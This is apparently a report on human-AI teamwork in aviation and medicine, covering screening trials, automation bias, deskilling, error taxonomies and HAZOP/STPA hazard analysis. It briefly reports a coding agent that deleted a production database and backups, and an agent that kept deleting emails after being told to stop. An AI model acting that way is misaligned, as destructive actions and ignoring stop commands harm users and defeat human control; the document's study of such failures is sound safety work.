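The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram. In a trial of about 106,000 women, half had this standard reading, while software sorted the other half's mammograms by risk. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, explain how it divided the work:

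| AI risk score | Approximate share of examinations | Radiologists who read it | What the AI marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 70% | One | Nothing |
| 8 or 9 | 20% | One | Suspicious areas |
| 10 | 10% | Two | Suspicious areas |

The radiologists could see the risk score from the start but were told to display the marks, which were hidden by default, only at the end of a reading. For the riskiest 1% of examinations, they were told to recall the woman unless the AI's finding was obviously false.

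With AI, the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and the rate of false positives was about the same. They also did 44.2% less reading.

Finding more cancers at screening doesn't prove that fewer are missed, so the researchers also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That 12% reduction could be due to chance, but AI is unlikely to have raised the rate by more than 18%, which is within the trial's 20% limit. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

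Results from routine breast screening are also favourable. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations with AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. A German study of about 463,000 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study was randomised, so other differences may explain part of the improvement.

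In the Swedish trial, it probably helped that radiologists examined each image before seeing the AI's marks. They could form an independent opinion first, then check any marked area by looking at it again. The AI also directed the second radiologist to the cases most likely to need one. The trial tested the whole arrangement at once, so its results can't be used to separate the effect of each part. A low score from the AI might still have made some radiologists less careful, but any such effect was too small to cancel the gains.

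EASA's option of working separately and then comparing results follows the same order, but a controller with ten seconds to consider a new runway sequence does not have time to do this.

### When does a team beat its best member?

The mammography trial compared radiologists using AI with radiologists alone, but did not test whether the AI would have done better without them. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone addressed that question in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) by pooling 106 experiments. On average, people using AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

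When people were better than the AI, the two together tended to do better than either alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse. Human-AI combinations also did worse at choosing between options than at creating something, such as text or an image.

In nearly all the experiments in the meta-analysis, which were published between 2020 and mid-2023, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. Other arrangements can do better. In *Human–AI Collectives Most Accurately Diagnose Clinical Vignettes* (2025), Nikolas Zöller and colleagues used a fixed rule to combine separate diagnoses from physicians and language models. Mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only physicians or only models, largely because physicians and models made different errors.

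Similarly, *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports a breast screening study in which one radiologist and an AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone found 2% fewer. These differences are small and could be partly due to chance. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the radiologists in that study could not see the AI's results when they read the images. The AI therefore could not influence their first opinion.

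AI advice to a single doctor may also work better than the GPT-4 trial suggested. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient care tasks. It also cites other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors have training in AI or a workflow designed for collaboration.

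At Level 2, the user remains accountable and can intervene, so for certification it is usually more relevant to compare the team with the same crew working without the AI than with the AI alone. But if the AI alone would do better than the team, an applicant can't assume that the user's checks make the operation safer.

### The reliability paradox

Users of a more reliable AI see fewer errors and have less reason to look for them. Suppose an AI is wrong once in 100 decisions and its user catches 70% of the errors. A newer version is wrong once in 1,000, but the user has come to rely on it and catches only 30%.

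| In 10,000 decisions | AI errors | Errors the user catches | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older AI, 70% caught | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Newer AI, 30% caught | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Newer AI, if the user still caught 70% | 10 | 7 | 3 |

The upgrade makes the AI ten times better but the team only about four times better (30 ÷ 7). It is still worthwhile, but an applicant might reuse the old catch rate and predict 3 errors when there will be 7.

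If the AI makes errors at a rate *e* and the user catches a fraction *c* of them, the rate that remains is *e*(1 − *c*). A better AI can make the team worse if the user caught nearly all of the older AI's errors but catches a smaller fraction of the new one's. If users had caught 95 of the older AI's 100 errors, 5 would have remained, and the upgrade would have raised that to 7.

These catch rates are invented, but experiments support the general pattern. In *Automation-Induced Complacency for Monitoring Highly Reliable Systems* (2007), Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo found that people detected fewer failures when they monitored a more reliable system.

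Users may be slower to suspect an AI that is almost always right, and a mammography study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues provides indirect support for this. The images came from routine screening, where cancer is rare and the original radiologists had recalled 61% of the women with cancer. In the study, half the women had cancer, and radiologists working without AI recalled 81% of those women. They also recalled about a third of the healthy women, compared with 2% in routine screening. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the study's radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became more ready to suspect it. This explanation is uncertain because the original radiologists were different people and had different information.

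Checking can also introduce errors. The user of the older AI catches 70 errors in 10,000 decisions. If they also wrongly overrule 0.7% of the AI's 9,900 correct decisions, they add about 70 new errors, which cancels the benefit of checking. With the newer AI, wrongly overruling just 0.03% of correct decisions cancels the benefit. Many unnecessary rejections are harmless, as when a controller keeps a slightly slower runway sequence. But harmful ones help to explain why adding a person to a better AI often made results worse in the meta-analysis.

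This doesn't mean the user should stop checking, because the calculation covers only decisions that the AI was designed to make, with the information it had. It leaves out cases where a pilot hears a runway change that the AI has missed, or has to take over when the AI stops working.

### Does using AI erode skill?

That pilot's ability to take over depends partly on how much skill they keep after months of working with the AI. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced a detection AI in late 2021. The AI switched on automatically on some days and off on others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without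 AI before and after its introduction.

Before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

Skill loss is one explanation, but the centres also became much busier. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity for patients on waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. Doctors may have been more hurried, and the patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not record. The largest falls came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by chance.

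Lost skill alone may not explain the drop in detection. Even with AI, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, below the 28.4% that doctors had achieved before they had any AI, so something else may have lowered detection in all examinations. Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently, suggesting that earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefits because doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without it.

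In one of several replies to the study, a letter by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that doctors may be shifting their skill from spotting growths towards exposing the whole bowel wall and judging what they find. They consider this shift safe only if hospitals preserve doctors' ability to work without AI, so they recommend regular practice with it switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The Polish researchers replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs controlled trials.

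A longer study in Japan found no decline. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo et al., 2025) followed one hospital for three years after it installed AI in half of its examination rooms. In 4,712 matched examinations, doctors who had been good at finding adenomas improved even when working without AI, while the weaker ones stayed the same.

That study also has limits. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an accompanying editorial, calls the results reassuring but notes that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI and that the study left out beginners. Two critics also noted that doctors had found 31 invasive cancers without AI and only 16 with it. In *Reply to Henry and East*, the researchers answered that these cancers were too large for the AI to make much difference, and that the patients had probably differed in ways the matching missed.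 If so, similar differences could have affected the main result. Together, the two studies don't settle whether AI erodes doctors' skills.

In aviation, automation seems to erode some skills more than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with the automation off. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, if rusty, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position, planning the next step and recognising instrument failures. Level 2 systems take over more of this mental work than an autopilot does, so a pilot who can still land by hand may be out of practice at diverting without COMBI.

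### From the laboratory to trained crews

Unlike most participants in these experiments, pilots and controllers have trained to monitor and challenge each other. The students who flew in pairs had no such training, so their results are a poor guide to how an airline crew would perform.

Training does not remove these errors. The radiologists and physicians who followed wrong advice were professionals. According to Skitka, a related NASA simulation with two-pilot crews also found automation bias. The simulation did not include pilots flying alone, so it could not show how much the second pilot helped.

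The size of these effects is much less certain than their existence. Laboratory participants face no real consequences, which may make them less careful than a crew with passengers. But experiments also contain far more AI errors than normal operations, and frequent errors keep people alert. The radiologists in Dratsch's study received 12 wrong suggestions in 40 cases. If an AI is wrong once in 1,000 suggestions, a controller who receives 100 suggestions a shift would see one error every ten shifts on average.

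Errors this rare are difficult to study in simulator trials. If eight controllers each received 100 suggestions from that AI, the trial would most likely contain no errors or one, which is too few to measure how often controllers catch them. Researchers can add errors deliberately, but controllers who see several in one morning will probably start looking for more. They may then catch a larger share of errors in the simulator than they would after six months of nearly faultless advice.

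## Do existing human-error taxonomies miss anything?

A trial with few AI errors can't reveal every way users go wrong, so designers also work from lists of errors that people have made before. A human-error taxonomy is a structured list of such errors, usually with their causes. Investigators use taxonomies to sort accidents, and designers use them to predict what users will get wrong. Both can easily overlook an error that isn't on the list. EASA expects AI to contribute to "a new typology of human errors", which existing taxonomies may not fully cover.

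### What the main taxonomies classify

In *Human Error* (1990), the psychologist James Reason sorted errors by whether the fault lay in the plan or in carrying it out. In a slip, the plan is right but the person carries it out wrongly, as when a pilot turns the heading knob instead of the speed knob. In a lapse, the person forgets a step. In a mistake, the person does what they intended, but the plan is wrong. Reason treated deliberate departures from rules separately, as violations.

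The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen had already distinguished three levels at which people control what they do. Skill-based behaviour is practised and nearly automatic. Rule-based behaviour applies a known response to a familiar situation, and knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning through an unfamiliar one. Reason combined the two schemes by placing slips and lapses at the skill level and mistakes at the other two. Distinguishing slips from mistakes is useful to designers because a guard over a switch can stop a slip, but a pilot who has mistakenly decided to press the switch will lift the guard. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) still defines errors in these terms.

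The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed for the US Navy, also covers organisational causes of error. It has four levels: unsafe acts, the preconditions for them (such as fatigue or poor crew coordination), supervision, and organisational influences. Unsafe acts include decision errors, skill-based errors, perceptual errors and violations.

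Scarborough, Bailey and Pounds (2005), in *Examining ATC Operational Errors Using the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, compared ten taxonomies and models for the FAA and found HFACS the easiest to adapt to air traffic control. They then used it to classify the causal factors in 5,011 reports of controllers' operational errors, most of which involve aircraft getting too close together. Most factors were decision errors or skill-based errors. These categories are hard to act on because a designer can't tell from the label "decision error" which display to change. Scarborough and colleagues called for more research into what contributes to both kinds of error.

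TRACEr examines the controller's thinking in more detail. Shorrock and Kirwan built it from several linked lists, described in *Development and application of a human error identification tool* (2002). An external error mode describes what the controller visibly did or failed to do. An internal error mode identifies the mental function that failed, such as perception or memory. A psychological mechanism gives the reason for the failure, such as hearing what one expected to hear. *Technique for the Retrospective and Predictive Analysis of Cognitive Errors* describes other lists, which cover the task, the information and equipment involved, and conditions that affect performance. Analysts can use TRACEr to explain an incident or to predict errors with a new design.

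SHERPA, which David Embrey introduced in 1986, is mainly used to predict errors. The analyst breaks a job into steps, labels each step by type, such as action, check or communication, and goes through the standard errors for that type. A controller who has to check the wind before clearing a departure, for example, might skip the check, read the wind for the wrong runway, or misread the number. The analyst then records the consequences of each plausible error, the chance of recovering from it and a remedy.

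### EASA's case for a new typology

In its 2024 concept paper, EASA goes through the classic types of error and predicts how AI will affect each one.

| Type | What EASA expects |
|---|---|
| Commission | More users will follow wrong output as systems move from Level 1B to 2A and 2B |
| Omission | Users will leave a task undone because they think the AI is doing it |
| Slip | Slips will matter more because users will have more outputs to acknowledge and approve |
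| Lapse | No reduction; users may forget to look up information, believing that the AI "has it covered" |
| Mistake | Users may misapply the AI's solutions or fail to consider other information |

All five names are old, and EASA mostly predicts that familiar errors will become more common or more serious. It gives reasons but no data. It also lists ways AI could cause errors, including biased training data, unfamiliar failures and reasoning that users can't follow. The list includes over-reliance but not rejecting correct advice. By September 2026, EASA was warning about both in its paper for Asia-Pacific aviation authorities.

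Analysts would have trouble with some terms, such as "omission". In the automation-bias experiments, omission errors were missed events, which call for better monitoring. EASA uses "omission" for a misunderstanding about who has a task, which calls for a clearer display of the division of tasks. Analysts could put both errors under the same heading and not notice that they need different fixes.

CS 25.1302 excludes only errors of skill in flying the aircraft by hand, although EASA also writes that it excludes slips. The rule therefore covers the slip of a pilot who means to press "reject" but presses "accept".

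### HF-26 to HF-30

EASA's concept paper has five objectives on managing users' errors. One of them, HF-26, covers errors that poor design provokes, for instance by making a pilot read a value on one screen, remember it and type it into another. EASA wants data scientists, domain experts, ethicists and user experience designers to work on the system together, predict common errors and remove their causes. They should then test the design with as wide a range of users as possible.

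HF-27 introduces the one new category, errors of "human-AI resource management" (HAIRM). EASA models it on crew resource management and gives six examples:

- the user doesn't keep to the current task allocation pattern;
- teamwork breaks down, perhaps through lack of trust or badly defined tasks;
- cross-checks are incomplete or incorrect;
- the user and the system misunderstand each other;
- the system's picture of the situation doesn't match the user's;
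- there is a problem with who has authority over a decision.

The entry on cross-checks contains the most testable standard. If an AI-based system replaces one of two people, the new procedures must be at least as effective as the old ones. An applicant could plant the same errors in simulated flights by two pilots and by one pilot with the AI, then compare how many each team catches. The entry on authority is the weakest because EASA notes that a Level 2B system can argue for a particular outcome but doesn't suggest how to prevent an error.

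Crew resource management may not be a sufficient model for human-AI teams. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) argues that taxonomies based only on human teams are unlikely to capture everything about them, especially in safety-critical work. For example, EASA's entry on task allocation describes a user who doesn't follow the agreed division of tasks, as a junior pilot might, but a system that acted outside its own tasks would cause the same confusion.

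HF-28 requires the system to tolerate users' errors, HF-29 requires opportunities to detect them, and HF-30 requires an efficient way of telling the user about them. The suggested methods include checking that an entry is a number, reading it back before acting on it, asking for it again, and logging errors to look for patterns. These methods suit typing errors, but a format check will not catch a controller who approves a bad proposal out of habit, because the approval is a valid entry.

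One suggestion under HF-29 is that the system detect when an expected action hasn't happened, such as a change of radio frequency when an aircraft enters the busy airspace around an airport. The same method could detect a task that the user and the system have each left to the other, provided that the system monitors tasks that aren't its own.

### Testing eight candidates for novelty

The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel separated the visible form of an error, which he called its phenotype, from its cause, or genotype. His method, described in *Cognitive Reliability and Error Analysis Method (CREAM)*, groups causes into individual, technological and organisational. The separation of form from cause can be used to test claims that an error is new, since the error may have a new form, have a new cause, or be a known error that has become more frequent.

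Almost no human error can be new in form, but an old form with a new cause can still be deadly. Hollnagel's basic forms, which Bolton (2017) reproduces, include starting an action too early, starting it too late and finishing it too early. People can also leave an action out, repeat it or do something unplanned, and there are few other possibilities. Pilots had selected the wrong rate of descent before the 1992 Strasbourg crash, but the suspected cause there, an ambiguous display, came with the glass cockpit.

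The table applies the test to eight errors that people might make with AI. "New" means new compared with conventional equipment. The predictions about frequency are judgements, because no service record exists to check them against.

| Candidate | Visible form | Likely cause | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a fluent wrong answer | The user acts on bad advice | Convincing wording and reasons | Partly new in cause |
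| Assuming the AI has a task | Nobody does the task | The division of tasks changed and the user missed it | Old in both, more frequent |
| Approving by habit | The user approves without checking | Long repetition with few bad proposals | Old in both, more frequent |
| Mismatched pictures | The user and the system act on different facts | One of them lacks information | Old in both, more frequent |
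| Misphrased requests | The system does something the user didn't want | The words had two possible meanings | Old in both, more frequent |
| Treating the AI as a person | The user leaves out a check or a piece of information | The user expects it to notice what a colleague would | New in cause |
| Outdated mental model after an update | The user's action suits the old version | Developers can't list every change in a learned model's behaviour | Partly new in cause |
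| Errors passed between several AIs | The user approves a bad result | One AI relied on another's error | New in cause, and perhaps not a human error |

None of the eight is clearly new in form, but half have a cause that is at least partly new. A fluent wrong answer only just belongs in this half. A faulty altimeter can also look normal, but it doesn't give reasons for its reading. *Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) uses the term "false convergence" for accepting a flawed conclusion too soon because the output is fluent and confident. Confident human colleagues can have the same effect.

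People have also long treated computers as people outside aviation. In the 1960s, people confided in ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their own statements into questions. The new risk is that a pilot leaves something important unsaid because they treat the computer as a person.

Airlines are used to updates and train pilots on the differences between versions of an aircraft. But when an AI model is retrained, any list of differences will be incomplete.

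Some evidence for the last candidate comes from X-ray experiments. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026), a person and several AI agents ran three experiments. The person's errors were mostly slips, misread status information and poor estimates, which fit existing categories. But in 40% to 55% of corrections, more than one AI agent helped make, find or fix the error. A single participant made, found and fixed the error in only 7% to 13% of corrections. The person caught 12% of the agents' errors in two experiments and 26% in the third.

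A simpler version of this chain exists in ISA, where a wrong landing time from the learned model can lead the optimiser to produce a poor runway sequence. The controller who accepts that sequence may have acted reasonably. A taxonomy that starts from the user's action would begin with the last step in the chain instead of the model's error.

Hollnagel's distinction leaves out how easily people can recover from an error. *When misunderstanding meets artificial intelligence* reports that ambiguous misunderstandings did more harm to trust, communication and performance in human-AI teams than in human teams, although several of the differences were only marginally significant. Human teams had more ways to repair a misunderstanding, including emotional cues and talking through the context. A misphrased request, though a familiar kind of error, can therefore have worse consequences in a human-AI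 team.

Speed also affects recovery. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that deleted a production database and its backups in about nine seconds. A person could make the same error by hand, but would probably take long enough for a colleague to intervene.

### A runway incident in HFACS and TRACEr

In an invented incident, a tower controller works with a Level 2B assistant that can check readbacks. At 10:00 traffic is building, so the assistant offers to take over the checks and the controller agrees. At 10:25 it offers to hand them back. The controller has approved 40 prompts that morning and taps "accept" without reading this one.

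At 10:31 the controller tells the driver of an inspection vehicle to stop before the runway. The driver replies "entering the runway". The controller is busy with another flight, thinks the assistant is still checking readbacks, and misses the error. The assistant recognises the words correctly but raises no alarm, because checking readbacks is no longer its task. The controller then sees the vehicle on the runway and orders an approaching aircraft to go around.

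| Part of the incident | HFACS | TRACEr |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the task unread | Skill-based error | Action error, caused by habit |
| Missing the wrong readback | Skill-based error | Failure to detect, caused by distraction |
| Conditions | Complacency; technological environment | Workload; trust in equipment; interface design |
| Organisation | Possibly poor procedures or training | Little detail |

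Both codings are reasonable, and TRACEr's is more informative. But with minor changes, either could describe a distracted controller who relied too much on an ordinary alarm. The codes don't record that the task had changed hands six minutes earlier, or that the controller and the assistant disagreed about who had it. They also don't record that the assistant had the information to prevent the incident but was designed not to use it, which is the most useful fact for a designer.

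A good investigator would put all of this in the written account, but this detail is lost when a safety department with 500 reports counts the codes. If "complacency" is the most common code, the department will probably order a briefing on staying alert. The better remedies here are an assistant that reports a dangerous readback no matter who has the task, and a prompt that the controller can't accept with the same tap as everything else.

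Recording four more facts would preserve most of what the codes lose: who had the task according to the system, who the user thought had it, when it last changed hands, and what relevant information the system had but didn't pass on. The records that EXP-09 requires could supply three of these, if they are detailed enough. Only the user can say who they thought had the task, and they may misremember.

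### Familiar errors and coarse labels

The existing science is arguably sufficient. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley described misuse (relying on automation too much), disuse (neglecting it) and abuse (designers automating without considering the effect on the operator). These three categories cover most of what went wrong in the experiments with AI. Human attention and memory haven't changed, so the older research on why people stop checking automation should still apply.

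Irshad and Walsh (2024), in *Identifying Human Errors and Error Mechanisms from Accident Reports*, tested whether lessons about error carry over between industries. They used language-processing software to search 3,826 aviation records and 2,979 railway records, and identified fourteen human errors in aviation and nine on the railways. Only three were common to both. But they judged that most of the errors and causes could inform safety in the other industry, if engineers adapted them and left out those specific to one domain. Lessons from the autopilot could likewise inform the design of an AI assistant, if they were adapted.

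Critics object that the existing terms explain too little. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that "complacency" often just renames what happened. Investigators say an operator missed something because of complacency, then cite the miss as evidence of complacency. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki had argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed event doesn't prove complacency, because a person with many things to watch will miss some events even with the best possible pattern of looking. An investigator would have to show that the person looked less often than the situation required.

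In 2008, Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens answered similar criticism of situation awareness, workload and trust by citing experiments in which researchers had measured each concept separately from the outcome. That is a fair defence of the research, but few incident reports contain such measurements.

The term "human error" is itself controversial. *State of science evolving perspectives on human error* acknowledges that the term's simplicity has helped specialists explain their work, but warns of unintended consequences for safety and justice. With AI, for example, the user may take the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, a position the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". In the runway incident, both codings start with what the controller did. Neither has an obvious place for the decision to keep the assistant silent.

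The critics are right about what a designer needs, but providing it doesn't require a new psychology. Habit and distraction explain the controller's part in the incident well enough. The old taxonomies lack a standard way to describe the AI's part and the state of the arrangement between the AI and the controller.

### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently proposed several ways to fill this gap. The most thoroughly documented is a taxonomy by Wang and colleagues, who derived twelve kinds of failure from 695 incidents in two public databases. They classify what broke down between the person and the AI, without trying to infer what anyone was thinking.

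| Stage | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|
| During the interaction | Unclear role of the AI; unclear source of information; limited visibility; insufficient control; going beyond the request |
| When something is wrong | Nobody notices; no time to intervene; intervention fails; no effective repair |
| Over time | Drifting behaviour; authority that spreads beyond its original purpose; unhealthy dependency |

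Some of these distinctions would be useful in certification. There was no time to intervene when the database disappeared in nine seconds. In another incident, intervention failed because an agent kept deleting emails after its user repeatedly told it to stop. A pilot's override could be inadequate for either reason, but the remedy would be more warning in the first case and a working stop control in the second.

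In the runway incident, "limited visibility" would point an investigator towards the display, which did not make the division of tasks obvious. But the taxonomy has no category for approving by habit, so the investigator would still need Reason or TRACEr to describe the controller's part.

Wang and colleagues found all twelve kinds of failure both when users were involved at every step and when the AI worked more independently, but the details differed. For example, users of less autonomous systems typically missed a single action, such as a smart speaker sending a private conversation to someone, while users of more autonomous systems could lose track of a whole course of work. This supports the view that AI mostly alters known problems. However, many of the incidents involved consumer products and untrained users, and the databases contain only failures that became public.

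The consultancy Human Reliability proposes extending SHERPA. In its *AI Agents and Human Performance*, Dominic Furniss recommends a task analysis that assigns every step to a person or an AI and shows where information passes between them. The analyst then looks for failures of the AI, of interaction and of system design. In the runway example, "assistant returns readback checks" would become a separate step, and the analyst would have to ask what happens if the controller doesn't take in the checks.

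Furniss also includes working around the automation, an error missing from EASA's six HAIRM examples. In a study of intensive care, nurses told researchers that they sometimes gave an urgent drug without a prescription when no doctor was available. The researchers thought of a system that would let a nurse record this and alert a doctor. The nurses said this would never be possible, because managers would ban the practice if they learned of it. An AI designed around the official rules would have blocked the drug or driven nurses to bypass the system. Under HFACS, this would be a routine violation, which is accurate but doesn't show that the rule was impractical.

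In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) start from an existing model of human-autonomy teams and look for ways each interaction could fail, using an assistant for a command and control system as their example. Ahmed and colleagues group risks from several professions into six clusters, including misplaced trust, loss of skill and unclear accountability. These clusters could help an organisation plan, but they are too broad for coding an incident, and Ahmed and colleagues leave testing to future research.

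### Do independent coders agree?

A taxonomy is useful for counting errors only if different people code the same incident in the same way. Raw agreement can be misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two coders each assign a category to 10% of incidents at random. They will agree on 82% of incidents by chance (0.1² + 0.9²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

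If those coders agreed on 95% of incidents, kappa would be (0.95 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or about 0.72. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Wang and colleagues had two people independently code 139 of the 695 incidents. Agreement was good, with kappa ranging from 0.74 to 0.93 for the kinds of failure and reaching 0.95 for the level of autonomy. But the coders had also developed the categories, revising them over more than sixteen rounds, so airline investigators with only the written definitions would probably agree less often. The team also checked for missing categories by sampling 280 incidents that its search had not selected. Of these, 23 belonged in the study, and all fitted the existing twelve categories. That is encouraging, although people who know a list well may be inclined to make new cases fit it.

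There is more evidence on HFACS, but it is mixed. Of the ten schemes that Scarborough and colleagues compared in 2005, only HFACS had measurements of agreement from several studies. *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2016) found it reliable, and coders agreed slightly more with their own earlier work than with each other. But Nikki Olsen and Steven Shorrock, one of TRACEr's developers, reported in 2010 that an Australian military version was not reliable when air traffic controllers used it.

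Adding categories for AI has a clear benefit, because people tend to find what a list prompts them to look for. In *A novel approach to patient safety education*, 30 students identified an average of 5.5 human factors behind medical errors before learning HFACS and 36.7 afterwards. But a longer list of factors isn't necessarily more accurate, and finer categories give coders more chances to disagree. Facts such as who had the task at 10:31 are safer additions than new psychological labels, because two investigators can read them from the same log.

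## How can failures of the team be found before service?

Designers can learn from a taxonomy what kinds of error to expect, but not where an error would do harm in a new operation. Hazard analysis is a structured search for those places, and it can start while the system exists only as drawings. The oldest methods, such as fault trees, begin with parts that break, but neither aircraft in the Überlingen collision had a fault. Stroeve and colleagues point out that engineers developed these methods for physical components, and that the methods work less well for software and people.

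### HAZOP

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A group of specialists and users divides an operation into steps, then combines each step with guide words such as "no", "late", "more" and "other than". For the step "the controller receives the new sequence", "late" might suggest a sequence that arrives after the controller has cleared an aircraft. For each plausible deviation, the group records the causes, the consequences, the existing safeguards and any changes it recommends. SHERPA is similar but covers only human errors.

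Stroeve and colleagues describe a one-day HAZOP of ISA, the runway sequencing assistant. The participants were a chairman, a secretary, ISA's product owner and three tower controllers who had used ISA in a simulator. To help them look for mismatches, the project had first drawn up a timeline that showed, for each moment, the real state of the traffic, what the controller probably believed and what ISA had computed.

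The group compared two ways ISA could fail when checking for arrivals that fly too fast. Under "not done", ISA doesn't detect the excess speed and proposes nothing. Under "other than", it reports a fast arrival when there isn't one. The group thought the false alarm was more serious because it could damage trust and lead to a dangerous sequence. They expected the controller to notice a fast arrival even if ISA proposed nothing, though perhaps a little late.

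That looks optimistic. In the automation-bias experiments, students with a computer aid missed far more of the events that the aid failed to announce than students without an aid did. A HAZOP depends on its members' judgement, and here the controllers were judging how alert they themselves would be.

The guide word "more than" led the group to realise that ISA might issue one new sequence after another as traffic built up, so they suggested limiting each change to three flight strips. The controllers also suggested using ISA only some of the time, to keep up their skills. No data scientists took part, so the group considered wrong outputs but not what inside ISA might cause them.

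### STPA

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats an accident as a failure of control. Nancy Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, calls it a relatively new technique that uses an extended model of how accidents happen. Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi (2023), in *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory*, set out its four steps:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as a collision, and the hazards that could lead to them.
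2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each process and what feedback comes back.
3. Identify unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because a controller gives it, doesn't give it, gives it too early or too late, or continues it for too long or too short a time.
4. Work out how each unsafe action could happen, and write requirements to prevent it.

In STPA, a "controller" can be a person, a computer or an organisation. Each has a model of the process it controls, and many unsafe actions happen because that model is wrong.

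Kopeikin and colleagues describe an operator who must approve plans for a fleet of drones. The unsafe action is approving a plan that no longer suits the mission. One possible cause is that the software revises its plans so often that the operator is always reviewing a new one. This could happen even if every part of the system works as designed. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) gives as the main reason for using STPA that timing mismatches and wrong assumptions can make correctly working parts unsafe together.

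STPA seems to need little adaptation for AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) reports that the step of identifying unsafe control actions carried over almost unchanged, although whether an action came "too late" often depended on the people and organisations around the system.

*Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a study of electric air taxis, argues that methods like HAZOP mostly consider operators' errors and often treat them as random. STPA also covers managers, trainers and procedures, and requires analysts to explain why a person would make the error. This slightly overstates the difference, because the ISA group did discuss training and complacency, though a HAZOP group can complete every row of its table without discussing either.

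### One landing sequence, two methods

In a hypothetical example, aircraft A and B are due to arrive at the same time at the point where their routes join. Slowing either one would create a safe gap. The plan is for A to go first, but an assistant calculates that letting B go first would be more efficient and shows the controller the new order. Unless the controller presses "object" within 15 seconds, the assistant sends A an instruction to slow down. The controller can also instruct either aircraft by radio, but the assistant doesn't receive radio calls.

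A HAZOP group would apply guide words to each exchange, such as "the assistant shows the new order" and "the controller objects". An STPA analyst would start from the hazard, two aircraft too close together, and consider when the instruction "slow A" could cause it:

- The assistant doesn't slow A, although the controller has seen the new order and is relying on it.
- The assistant slows A after the controller has slowed B.
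- The assistant slows A too late to create a gap.
- A stays slow for too long, and the aircraft behind catches up.

Slowing both aircraft is the easiest of these to overlook. Suppose the controller decides to keep A first and tells B by radio to slow down. Controllers can reject ISA's proposals by working in the old order, so a controller used to ISA might see no need to press "object". The assistant treats the lack of an objection as consent and slows A. Both aircraft arrive later, but still at the same time. The designers could prevent this by requiring the controller's approval, or by making the assistant check that neither aircraft has already begun to slow.

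| Hazard | Would a HAZOP find it? | Would STPA find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The countdown runs, but the new order never appears on the display | Yes, with "no" | Yes |
| The controller objects after 16 seconds | Yes, with "late" | Yes |
| The controller's objection cancels a different proposal, which has just replaced the first | Yes, with "other than" | Yes |
| The assistant slows A after the controller has slowed B | Probably only in part | Yes |
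| Managers chose the 15-second limit after trials in light traffic | Probably not | Yes, if the control structure includes managers |
| Safe but pointless changes delay flights | Yes, with "more" | Only if the analyst counts delay as a loss |

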